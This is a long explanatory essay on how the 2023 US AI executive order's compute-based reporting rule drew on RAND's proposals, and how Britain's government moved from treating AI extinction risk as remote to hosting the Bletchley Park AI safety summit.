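None of the officials quoted here names the pause letter or the extinction statement as a reason for the order. Prabhakar listed the people who had informed the administration's work, including chief executives, critics, civil society leaders and hundreds of people who answered a public request for comments, but she mentioned neither letter. Reed and Zients didn't mention them to the Associated Press either. The claim that the letters led to the order comes from outside government, in the paper by Roussel and colleagues.

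Officials had reasons not to credit the letters even if the letters had influenced them. Reporters called the pause letter Elon Musk's, the press secretary had dismissed it in March, and no administration likes to admit that it acted because of a petition. But these officials readily credited Obama, a laptop demonstration and even a Tom Cruise film, which slightly weakens this explanation for their silence. Crediting the film was easy, though, because its makers weren't asking the White House for anything.

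Officials' silence about the letters is weak evidence that the letters played no part, as some invented figures show. Suppose an official would fail to mention the letters 95 per cent of the time if the letters had played no part, and 70 per cent of the time if they had played a large one. One official's silence would then favour "no part" by a ratio of about 1.4, which would raise a 50 per cent probability to about 58 per cent. Five officials' silences would give a ratio of about 4.6 if they were independent. But colleagues in one White House usually agree on what to say in public, so the combined ratio would be somewhere between 1.4 and 4.6.

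Buchanan came closest to crediting public alarm. When ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, asked him how different groups had begun paying attention to AI, he named the research of 2020, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, ChatGPT and "the Kevin Roose article in the New York Times in 2023", which he said had brought AI to new, non-technical people. He most likely meant Roose's February report of an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which appeared five weeks before the pause letter. But he didn't specify the article, and Roose also wrote the newspaper's May story on the extinction statement.

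## The executive order's reporting rule and RAND's part in it

There is fairly good evidence that RAND, a non-profit research organisation that has worked on American security for 75 years, helped with the reporting rule in section 4.2 of the executive order. RAND has acknowledged that its researchers contributed to the order, and its chief executive had proposed a very similar rule to Congress six months before Biden signed the order. However, the officials who described the order's origins didn't name a think tank as a source of its text.

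### What companies had to report

Most of the order directed federal agencies, but the reporting rule applied to private companies. It covered any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security. Such a company had to tell the government about its current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights, and how it protected both from attack. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests and what it had done in response.

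The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on those tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. The seven companies had promised in July to test for much the same things, so this part of the rule probably came from those voluntary commitments. The rule didn't require companies to pass the tests or to wait for approval before releasing a model.

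Anybody who owned or acquired a large enough computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

Officials can't easily tell whether a model is dangerous before it exists, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. The Commerce Department was to work out the exact conditions. In the meantime, these thresholds applied:

- 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) for training a general model
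- 10^23 operations, a thousand times fewer, for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA
- 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster

A cluster just large enough to require reporting, running at full capacity, would need 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. That September, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, described 10^26 operations as several times more than any previous AI system had used, so the rule would first apply to the next generation of models.

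The White House based the rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Applying a Korean War law on industrial supplies to AI companies' safety tests took a somewhat creative legal interpretation. But it allowed the White House to require reporting, after it had been able to get only promises from the companies in July.

### The recording and the drafts

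Brendan Bordelon's December 2023 Politico article, "Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order", drew on a recording of an internal RAND meeting held shortly before Biden signed the order. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, said at the meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected from the White House the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

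Matheny presumably didn't expect the public to hear this, so it is better evidence than most of what people have said about 2023. But a chief executive talking to staff has reason to make their work sound important. And "informed" could mean anything from RAND supplying the text to somebody on the drafting team reading a RAND paper.

Bordelon also reported that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which includes the reporting rule. If true, this is much stronger evidence than the recording. But nobody has published a draft, and the claim seems to have come from an AI researcher whom Politico didn't name.

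Other outlets repeated the story, sometimes with additions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) said that RAND's work included "drafting the final documents", but the RAND spokesman it quoted, Jeffrey Hiday, had said only that RAND does research and shares it with policymakers. Because these accounts depend on Politico, they don't make the claim about drafts any more likely to be true.

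RAND has never disputed that it helped with the order. A spokesperson apparently told Politico that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025, according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, a spokesperson said that RAND's chief executive, Matheny, had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND's "researchers did provide technical expertise and analysis to inform the EO" when policymakers asked for it.

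By then President Trump had revoked the order, and RAND was seeking to advise his administration, so it had a motive to distance Matheny from Biden's policy. The denial may still be literally true if he left the work to Alstott. But it fits poorly with Matheny's testimony to Congress, where he had proposed the main elements of the rule.

The admission about initial recommendations may matter more than whether RAND wrote any of the text. Liberty Nation, a partisan site, quotes the researcher who spoke to Politico as saying that RAND became an "influence operation" by being the first to recommend key provisions. The researcher would have considered it technical assistance if RAND had only helped officials carry out their own priorities. That distinction is sensible, but RAND's point that policymakers asked for help doesn't settle which kind of help it gave, since officials might ask what to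 do about large models or only how to word a threshold in a policy they have already chosen.

### Senator Cruz's comparison

On 13 September 2024, less than eight weeks before the presidential election, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny to demand an account of RAND's role. His hostile letter treated the order as part of a plan to censor Americans, although the reporting rule is about weapons, hacking and the security of models, not opinions.

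Cruz was also careless with some facts. He wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND helped to draft the order, but Matheny had spoken at an internal meeting, and the words quoted from it don't mention drafting. He also called Matheny a current member of the trust that helps to choose Anthropic's directors, but according to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Matheny's term had been due to end the previous December. Cruz's footnotes on RAND's part in the drafting rely mainly on Politico, so he probably had no internal documents when he wrote.

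One of his claims is easy to check. He wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. The recommendations of Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, compare with the order as follows:

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
| --- | --- |
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips should report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Owners had to report clusters. The order set no security standard, and planned identity checks only for foreign cloud customers |
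| Developers of models above 10^26 operations should keep them secure during and after training | Developers had to report their security measures, with no minimum standard |
| Independent assessors should examine these models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers reported their own tests. The rule gave nobody the power to hold back a model |
| Companies and government should have a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No safe harbour |
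| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, should know their customers | Officials would write screening standards, and federally funded researchers would have to use sellers who met them |
| Sellers should screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same standards would cover this, but the order gave no length |

The order covers the subjects of five of the six recommendations but adopts none in full. Alstott generally wanted companies to meet a requirement, while the order only makes them submit a report. It omits his most ambitious idea, independent assessment similar to the government's review of rocket launches. Cruz was therefore wrong about "all six", though right that the two documents resemble each other.

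The most interesting part of the resemblance is the sections on DNA, because it is surprising for an order prompted by a chatbot to include rules for companies that sell genetic material by post. Alstott linked AI to DNA synthesis by arguing that AI was making pathogens easier to design while cheaper synthesis made them easier to build. Still, the order directed officials to draw on "existing United States Government guidance" about screening, so specialists inside the government had also worked on the problem.

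The testimony's date also limits what it can prove. Alstott spoke six weeks before the signing, when the White House had been working on the order for at least two months. If he was already supplying drafts, he may have been repeating to senators his advice to the White House, or recommending what he knew it was going to do. In the second case, the resemblance would show that RAND was close to the drafting, but not that the ideas were RAND's. We need texts from before the drafting began to find out whose ideas they were.

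### Earlier versions of the rule

Matheny had been making similar proposals to Congress since the spring. On 8 March 2023, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), he asked senators to consider tracking "where high-performance computing hardware goes and what it is being used for". This was six days before GPT-4 came out and two weeks before the date on the pause letter, so he can't have got the idea from the letter, which also called for tracking large pools of computing power.

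On 19 April, Matheny made the proposal that most closely matched the final rule. *Artificial Intelligence: Challenges and Opportunities for the Department of Defense* recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. On 22 June, Matheny repeated the proposal to a House committee in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and gave the threshold of 10^26 operations that later appeared in the order.

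| Date in 2023 | Source | Threshold for clusters | Threshold for training runs | Legal basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 March | Matheny | None given | None given | None given |
| 19 April | Matheny | 1,000 AI chips | 10^27 "bit operations" | Defense Production Act |
| 22 June | Matheny | 1,000 AI chips | 10^26 operations | None given |
| 19 September | Alstott | 10,000 advanced AI chips | 10^26 operations | None given |
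| 30 October | The order | 10^20 operations per second | 10^26 operations | Defense Production Act |

The change from 10^27 bit operations to 10^26 operations was probably a change of units rather than a tenfold reduction. "Bit operations" most likely means the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits each one handles, which is how the October 2022 chip export controls measured performance. Developers mostly trained models with 16-bit numbers, and 10^27 divided by 16 is about 6 × 10^25, for which the nearest power of ten is 10^26.

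The threshold for clusters did change. Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, the H100, could perform between 1 and 4 × 10^15 operations per second, depending on how one counts them. A cluster would have needed between 25,000 and 100,000 of these chips to reach the order's threshold, far more than either RAND witness had suggested in public. Either RAND gave different advice in private or officials chose this number themselves.

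Cruz would have had a better case if he had used Matheny's April testimony. Matheny gave it two weeks before the White House met the heads of the AI companies and about two months before the first report that officials were developing a set of federal actions, so he is very unlikely to have been describing a draft of the order. The two main remaining possibilities are that the drafters took the rule from RAND or that both took it from somewhere else.

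The threshold is poor evidence for deciding between them. Anybody who wanted a round number somewhat above the training compute of the largest existing models would have arrived at 10^26, and people writing online about AI risk also discussed a ceiling at that level for 2023. The use of the Defense Production Act is more distinctive, but government lawyers have few laws to choose from if they want to compel companies without going to Congress, and both Trump and Biden had used this one during the pandemic.

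Luke Muehlhauser, who ran grantmaking on AI governance at RAND's funder, Open Philanthropy, proposed similar ideas. Two days before Matheny's April testimony, his *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) proposed security and testing requirements for the most advanced models, and an antitrust safe harbour for companies that cooperated on safety. His first idea, as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), was to control the export of models above a compute threshold, which he suggested setting at the amount of computing power a billion dollars could buy. Muehlhauser stressed that these were his own tentative opinions and not the foundation's.

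By April 2023 a fairly small group of specialists was already discussing most of what went into the rule. It's hard to say which of them thought of each part first, but it's clearer that the rule came from people like them rather than from newspaper readers worried about ChatGPT.

### From Georgetown to the White House

Some members of that group had worked for the same employers for years. Matheny had run IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, then became founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He joined the Biden White House in 2021, where he led policy on technology and national security, and moved to RAND in July 2022, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) that Congress published. Alstott had also worked at IARPA and then in the White House, on the National Security Council and in the science office, before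 joining RAND.

Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, had directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner published details from hiring documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House and assigned him to help with AI policy. In 2023, Buchanan was working for Biden while Matheny ran RAND.

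Matheny had recommended this kind of career in a 2017 speech to an effective altruism forum. In the speech, quoted by Fox News, he said that government jobs offered "a lot of low-hanging fruit" and that even fairly junior officials could have great influence. He said people could also influence government from outside, at think tanks and contractors. RAND's spokesperson says he is interested in encouraging talented young people to enter public service. The speech fits both that description and the more suspicious one, since he was urging people who shared his concerns to take public jobs. It also shows that he had a strategy of influence through expertise long before ChatGPT made AI a political subject.

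The hiring documents are less scandalous than some critics suggest. Matheny recruited Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and other non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university each month, so CSET's donors weren't paying for a White House official. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed the law and the ethics rules, and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

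He responded to the charge that he took orders from a funder, but not to the milder claim that he and his former colleagues already agreed about a good deal and that he would naturally have listened to them. The published details are about his hiring, well before the order, so they can't show whether he discussed the reporting rule with anyone at RAND. But they show that RAND's experts had recently worked at the White House, so they didn't need a famous open letter to be heard there.

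### What the grants bought

Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. In 2023 it gave RAND two grants for work on AI, $5.5 million in April and $10.5 million in October. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records the October grant. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) mentions another $10 million in May for the study of biosecurity, which brings the total to $26 million. DailyAI's figure of "over $15 million" matches the April and May grants, while Cruz's $16 million covers the two for AI.

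Matheny could spend the gifts at his discretion. He used the April money for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Muehlhauser had recommended the gift, and Open Philanthropy explained it had been "impressed with Matheny's past work" at IARPA, CSET and the White House.

This explanation fits the argument that donors often choose people who already agree with them, which the Washington Examiner sets out alongside its criticisms. Open Philanthropy knew Matheny's views when it gave RAND the money. On 8 March he had asked the Senate to consider tracking computing hardware, and the first 2023 gift came in a later month. The October gift came too late to have had much effect on the order's text. The foundation had funded his work at CSET for years before the 2023 gifts, so he wasn't a stranger whose views it liked, but he'd already had a career in intelligence research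 before that funding began.

If the argument is right, the grants didn't change what Matheny believed, but they could still have changed what the government did. An official who needs a technical rule within a few weeks will turn to whoever has researchers available, and grants pay for researchers. VentureBeat reports that Matheny and Alstott helped write a RAND study, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, on protecting model weights, one of the subjects of the reporting rule. To tell whether the grants affected the order, one would need to know who paid for the time RAND's staff spent on it and whether they would have done the work anyway.

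The companies' interests explain this rule less well. Cruz argued that RAND had close ties to large AI companies that would benefit from the order, and Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust was a real connection. But the rule applied only to developers of the very largest models, potentially including Anthropic, and not to their smaller competitors. A company trying to burden its rivals would have asked for a much lower threshold.

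### The rule without RAND, and the order without the rule

RAND very probably influenced the reporting rule. Matheny had publicly proposed the rule's main elements and legal basis before the White House is known to have been planning an order. His organisation admits that it advised on the text, and its experts knew the officials involved. This is the best-documented case of private advice affecting any of the American measures of 2023.

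It is less clear how different the rule would have been without RAND. Buchanan and his colleagues had already built the chip export controls around computing power, and they might well have written a reporting rule based on computation by themselves, perhaps with a different threshold or without the sections on DNA. RAND's advisers had only recently left the government, so the influence of their advice in 2023 is hard to separate from that of their work as officials.

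None of this explains why Biden issued an executive order. Matheny's April proposal was about what the Defense Department could do, and he made his June proposal to a committee of Congress. Nobody has produced evidence that RAND persuaded Biden, Jeff Zients or Bruce Reed to issue an order. Even without section 4.2, the order would have been very long and covered other subjects.

RAND might have indirectly affected the decision to issue an order through the idea of using the Defense Production Act. The Act allowed an order to bind the companies, which, after the voluntary commitments, would have been more attractive to the White House than an order that only instructed agencies. This could have mattered only if somebody brought the idea to the president's senior staff before 21 July, when they announced that an order was coming. Cruz asked RAND for a list of meetings, according to the Benton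 Institute's summary of his questions, *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). If the list included a meeting with White House officials about the Act in June or early July 2023, that would be the first real evidence that RAND helped to bring about the order as well as to write it.

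## Britain's change of course and the Bletchley summit

At the end of March 2023, British ministers regarded human extinction by AI as an improbable risk that a future team of officials would monitor. Ten weeks later they announced an international summit on AI safety. ChatGPT had already been out for four months by the end of March, so Britain is the best 2023 case for finding out what else contributed to the policy surge.

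### A low-probability risk

The UK government's white paper of 29 March discussed existential risk in a box about risk assessment. Ministers planned a central team to monitor AI risks that no existing regulator covered. Its work would include "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence. They added that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk.

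Sunak's public estimate of the danger hardly changed afterwards. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), six days before the summit, he counted losing control of AI among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and told people not to lose sleep over it. He had apparently come to think that an unlikely catastrophe deserved more of the government's effort. So an explanation of Britain's change of course doesn't have to show that anyone persuaded him extinction was likely.

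### £100 million for national capability

The pause letter can't have prompted the Taskforce. The government first announced the Taskforce on 13 March in the Integrated Review Refresh, a review of foreign and defence policy. That was the day before GPT-4 was released and more than two weeks before newspapers covered the letter.

The UK government announced an initial £100 million for the Taskforce on 24 April. According to *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the Taskforce would invest in infrastructure for foundation models and in AI for public services, with the first pilots within six months. Ministers gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples of the technology, and cited research suggesting that such systems could triple national productivity growth.

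Safety was part of the plan from the start. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said that Britain could develop no greater capability than in the safety and reliability of these systems, because businesses and the public would then trust AI enough to adopt it. The next day, in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, Pieters (2023) told a forum for effective altruists that the main motive appeared to be economic growth. This reading is probably fair, since many of the forum's readers would have been delighted to find a government worried about extinction.

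The April plan already mentioned safety, so ministers could later shift the Taskforce's focus to it without asking for new money or admitting that they had changed their minds.

### Ian Hogarth

In April, between the white paper and the funding announcement, Ian Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI companies, warned in the Financial Times that the race to build "God-like" AI could "usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". The article spread widely, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023).

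On 18 June the government made Ian Hogarth chair of the Taskforce. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, describes a different job from the one ministers had advertised in April. It says his team would concentrate on "cutting-edge safety research" before the summit, and it does not repeat the earlier talk of pilots in public services.

The article may have got Hogarth the job, but it is less clear that he then changed the Taskforce. Officials listed his companies, his annual report on the state of AI and a visiting professorship among his qualifications, but left out the article and his signature on the pause letter. They had modelled the Taskforce on Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce, which a venture capitalist had run, so they might have looked for an investor anyway. Still, a government that mainly wanted faster adoption of AI is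 unlikely to have chosen a man who had just argued for slowing it down.

The second half fits the dates less well. By 24 May, almost four weeks before the appointment, the government was saying that the Taskforce would "advance approaches to AI safety". Ministers probably chose the Taskforce's new direction first and then looked for somebody suited to it.

Hogarth did influence what the Taskforce worked on. Although his article was about superintelligence, he told TIME that he would prioritize nearer-term risks, such as cyberattacks and the design of dangerous pathogens. He also hired well. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), the institute that grew out of the Taskforce was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026.

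### Downing Street on 24 May

Sunak was talking about limits on AI before he met the company heads. At the G7 summit in Hiroshima, which ended on 21 May, he said AI needed regulatory "guardrails", as UKTN (2023) reported.

Three days later Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind met Sunak in the cabinet room. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) bases its account of the meeting on two people with knowledge of it. After some polite discussion of AI's economic benefits, Sunak surprised them by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He invited them to a summit and got each of them to agree to let the government test new models before release.

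The joint statement they published the same day, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), is blander and has nothing about a summit or access to models. But Sunak announced the access deal on 12 June, and TIME dates it to this meeting, so the statement probably left out some of what they had agreed. We therefore can't assume that nobody raised a summit.

It records that the prime minister and the three executives discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". That discussion took place six days before the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement.

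### A question about an unpublished statement

TIME's sources also say Sunak wanted to know why the executives had signed a worrying declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. This is puzzling, because the declaration can only be the extinction statement, which was not yet public.

Sunak may have known about the statement in advance. Staff at several laboratories had seen the text before publication, and an adviser with friends in the companies could easily have told him about it. In that case, a statement written for the newspapers first reached the prime minister privately, and the public's reaction couldn't have prompted his question, because the public hadn't seen the statement yet.

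The conversation may instead have taken place later. On 12 June, Sunak appeared on stage with Hassabis at London Tech Week. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reports that someone there asked Sunak whether he believed in an existential risk. He could have put his own question to Hassabis that day. In that case, the published statement would have prompted his question, but too late to affect the May meeting. This doesn't fit TIME's description very well, since its sources remembered all three executives on one side of a table.

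The sources may also have misremembered, since TIME published their account almost 20 months after the meeting. They might have correctly remembered that Sunak asked the executives why they were so worried, but wrongly linked his question to the document that soon made their worry famous. He had other reasons to ask it on 24 May, such as Altman's testimony to the Senate eight days earlier.

Sunak himself seems to have muddled the order of events within two weeks. On 7 June he said that AI's creators had compared its risks with nuclear war and pandemics, and that this was "why I've actually been bringing the companies together", according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023). But he had brought the companies together before the comparison was public. He may only have meant that he shared the creators' general concern.

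Later accounts contain similar slips, probably because of hindsight. TIME writes that Sunak invited the executives to a summit planned for November, and Ritchie and colleagues write that in June he announced one for November at Bletchley Park. The June announcement said only "this autumn", and a Reuters report published by Inquirer, *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), noted that the government gave no date.

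Faulty memory is the simplest explanation, although advance knowledge is almost as plausible. TIME had two sources, but they could have discussed the meeting with each other since, which makes them weaker evidence against faulty memory. The Center for AI Safety could test the advance-knowledge explanation by checking when the three executives signed. If any of them signed after 24 May, Sunak can't have asked all three why they had signed.

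Whichever explanation is right, Sunak already knew about the subject before the extinction statement was published. The joint statement of 24 May is stronger evidence of this than anyone's recollection.

### Eight days from the statement to the summit

Sunak responded to the extinction statement on the day it came out, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He told broadcasters that people would be concerned by the reports and that he wanted them to be reassured. He also shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". This went further than the White House's answers that week, since he chose to share the statement.

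Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. In the third paragraph of the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, officials wrote that "last week dozens of leading experts warned" that AI could endanger humanity. No official source links any of the three measures of 2023 more directly to a public warning.

The link is still ambiguous. A press officer announcing a summit on AI safety would have mentioned the previous week's biggest AI safety story whether or not it had influenced the decision. Eight days is short, but the government could have decided on a summit in that time because it left the date, venue and guest list for later.

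Sunak also had a practical reason to announce the summit that week. He was in Washington for his first White House meeting with Biden, and prime ministers like to have something to announce on such trips. If officials had been considering a summit since the G7, the trip alone could explain the date, and the extinction statement would only have given the press release a good opening.

### Who proposed the summit

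TIME reports that Sunak invited the executives to a summit Britain was already planning, which would make it his idea, or at least his government's. Ritchie and colleagues write instead that the executives argued Britain could lead an international summit. They cite a 2024 Politico article by Vincent Manancourt, *Inside Britain's plan to save the world from runaway AI*, so their version was also published a year or more after the meeting.

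Both accounts could be true. Sunak might have said that he wanted Britain to take the lead, and the executives might have encouraged him and suggested a summit. One person in the room could then have remembered his ambition and another their suggestion. In the joint statement, the government called Britain "well placed to lead the international discussion", which fits either account.

If Britain was planning a summit before 24 May, neither the executives nor the extinction statement can have caused it. If the executives suggested it, Britain made the decision in the two weeks before 7 June, when the statement could have been decisive. The companies would then also have helped create an event about how governments should treat them. In the June press release, Amodei commended Sunak for "bringing the world together" and Hassabis looked forward to helping, but these comments are consistent with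 either account.

European legislators had already called for a global summit in April, and a House of Lords committee had done so in 2018. The Lords' plan had a different focus from Bletchley. The committee wanted a meeting on the ethical use of AI, and wrote in the same report that talk of superintelligent machines was out of proportion, since the real risks were "far more mundane". But both plans gave Britain the role of bringing others together. The committee worried that Britain would otherwise become a "passive observer", because it had less money for AI than the United States or China.

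No account of the May meeting records anyone mentioning the 2018 report. Officials could have thought of a summit without it, because holding one is among the few things a medium-sized country can do about a technology developed mostly elsewhere.

### How the agenda narrowed to frontier AI

In June the government said that the summit would consider "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". By September, the plans for the summit were almost entirely about frontier systems. In a written statement published by UK Parliament, ministers set objectives for the summit that included measures to "increase frontier AI safety". On 7 September they also renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

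Over the summer, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank founded by former civil servants, presented a paper at 10 Downing Street on regulating frontier models. It had worked on the paper with the Centre for the Governance of AI and with staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft. According to a CLTR memo from August, the audience included the prime minister's special advisers on AI and senior officials from the technology department.

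This is good evidence for private advice, since the right people heard the argument shortly before the agenda changed. But officials had already called the three companies "frontier AI labs" in the press release of 7 June, before CLTR and its partners published the paper. The paper therefore didn't bring the term into government, but it probably supplied a definition and a reason to leave out other kinds of AI.

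The government also ignored some of the advice it received. Its advisers had more influence over which systems it worried about than over how it responded. The paper discussed licences for the most powerful models, but Britain introduced none, and Sunak said in October that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate".

Some of them were moving into government. CLTR's head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, was informally advising several teams in the technology department that August and was about to be seconded there one day a week. David Krueger, the researcher who thought of the extinction statement, had a doctoral student who had been advising the department since April.

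Matt Clifford encouraged such moves. He chaired the government's agency for high-risk research, had advised on the Taskforce since April and became Sunak's representative for the summit. In June he told a conference of effective altruists in London that anyone who cared about AI safety should consider a secondment, because there was "a huge gap of knowledge and context on both sides". He also warned them that exaggerating apocalyptic risks seldom worked on policymakers. Yet he was himself a source of public alarm as well as one of the main private advisers. Earlier in June, in the week the summit was announced, he had made headlines by saying that within two years AI might be behind advances that "kill many humans".

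A narrow agenda also had practical advantages. The summit lasted two days and brought together the United States, China and the European Union, which disagreed about privacy, censorship and how to regulate AI products. Models that nobody had yet built were a less contentious subject, so officials could have chosen to focus on them without believing much of what CLTR told them.

The agenda broadened again before the delegates met. Clifford, who led the negotiations (TIME, *Matt Clifford*), told MPs that the roundtables covered bias, discrimination, misinformation and election interference as well as misuse (evidence published by UK Parliament). Participants in a roundtable on losing control of frontier AI concluded that current systems were "relatively easily controlled" (UK government, *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries*, 2023). Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National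 Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote that fears of extinction dominated some of the discussions "but by no means all" (Blavatnik School of Government, *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*).

### The charge of capture

Critics thought that outsiders with an interest in the result had taken over British policy. The campaign group The Citizens put the summit's focus on distant risks down to "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". It objected to the backgrounds of several people on the Taskforce. These are the outside ties of some of the people involved, including ones that other critics pointed out:

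| Person | Work for the government | Outside ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matt Clifford | Adviser on the Taskforce, then Sunak's representative for the summit | Co-founded an investment company whose backers include DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the Taskforce | Had invested in Anthropic and many other AI companies |
| David Krueger | Researcher on the Taskforce | Had $1 million from Open Philanthropy for his research |
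| Paul Christiano | Member of the Taskforce | Had led a team at OpenAI and co-founded a research centre that effective altruists paid for |
| Yoshua Bengio | Adviser to the Taskforce | Runs an institute that has received money from Google |
| Jess Whittlestone | Adviser to the technology department | Worked for CLTR, whose main funder was set up by a donor linked to effective altruism |

The Taskforce took on four organisations as partners in September. Three of them, including the Center for AI Safety, had also received money from donors linked to effective altruism.

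A government spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had influenced AI policy, and said that the Taskforce was also meant to spread AI's benefits. The government added that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement", which does not rule out looser ties. Hogarth worked without pay and agreed to sell his stakes in companies that built foundation models, which dealt with his financial interest but would not change his beliefs.

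The ties are real, but in 2023 the government would have struggled to hire experts without them. Few people had tested advanced models for dangerous abilities, and most of them had worked for the companies or taken grants from the same few donors. Critics had a better argument that ministers could have added people with other views. Luke Kemp, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected to secondments from organisations like the centre. He said people with such close connections to the bodies they wanted to regulate "can't be trusted as objective and fair regulators or scholars". His objection deserves more attention than the same complaint from an outside opponent because he was criticising his own field.

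The critics also tended to treat the companies and the effective altruists as a single interest. Open Philanthropy replied that many of its grantees wanted strong regulation despite the industry's objections. The dispute over access to models also supports distinguishing between the two groups. After Sunak announced the access deal, the government asked the companies for their models' weights. TIME reports that the companies refused, that the government gave way, and that officials privately admitted they should never have asked. The companies did agree not to keep logs of the government's tests.

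A government that took its instructions from the companies wouldn't have made that request. But the companies could refuse because the arrangement was voluntary and officials feared losing their goodwill. Company influence therefore explains the deal's limits much better than its existence. Martin, who took the danger of capture seriously, thought the government had walked "a very fine tightrope reasonably well".

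### What Sunak stood to gain

Sunak knew Silicon Valley well and liked technology. Gill (2023) calls him a "techno-optimist" in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank. He enjoyed meeting the heads of AI companies, which most prime ministers wouldn't have, and he probably needed less help than most to see why their product mattered.

Sunak also needed a role for Britain after Brexit. When it announced the summit, the government said that leaving the EU allowed it to act "more quickly and agilely". LBC reported a fear that the Americans and the Europeans would settle the rules without Britain. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that Sunak hoped for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory. He got neither, but both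 hopes suggest that he cared about bringing AI safety work to Britain as well as about AI safety itself.

Gill suggested that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, might also have seen AI as his best chance of a legacy and a welcome distraction from problems at home. But Gill thought he should be "taken at his word", because a summit on AI was unlikely to win many votes. Inviting China hurt Sunak politically, because hawks in his own party opposed it. That also suggests he was sincere, though he would have wanted China there too if he were seeking a grand occasion.

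Sunak's later actions help to separate these motives. If he had mainly feared a catastrophe, one might expect him to have proposed binding rules for the companies, at least for DeepMind in London. He declined, saying that the government couldn't write sensible laws for something it didn't yet understand. Instead he held a summit and founded an institute, which gave Britain a leading role and placed little burden on the industry. His argument for waiting was respectable, and the institute was meant to provide the missing understanding. Even so, a wish for national influence explains the form of his policy at least as well as fear does.

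Sunak's wish for a global role in AI doesn't explain why he chose extreme risks as the summit's subject, since he could have held one on investment or on AI in medicine. He gave his reason in October, in a speech whose text effective altruists posted as *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*. After quoting the extinction statement, he said that when so many of AI's developers warned of such risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He would probably have cited experts' warnings in public even if an adviser had persuaded him in private, but he could have cited many other experts or his own officials' reports instead of this statement.

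The summit may also have hurried the Americans. Biden signed the executive order two days before it began, and newspapers wrote that he had upstaged Sunak. Martin thought they could just as well have written that Britain had given Washington a deadline. A deadline could explain why Biden signed in October rather than December, but the White House had been preparing the order since July at the latest.

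### Why the same arguments worked in 2023

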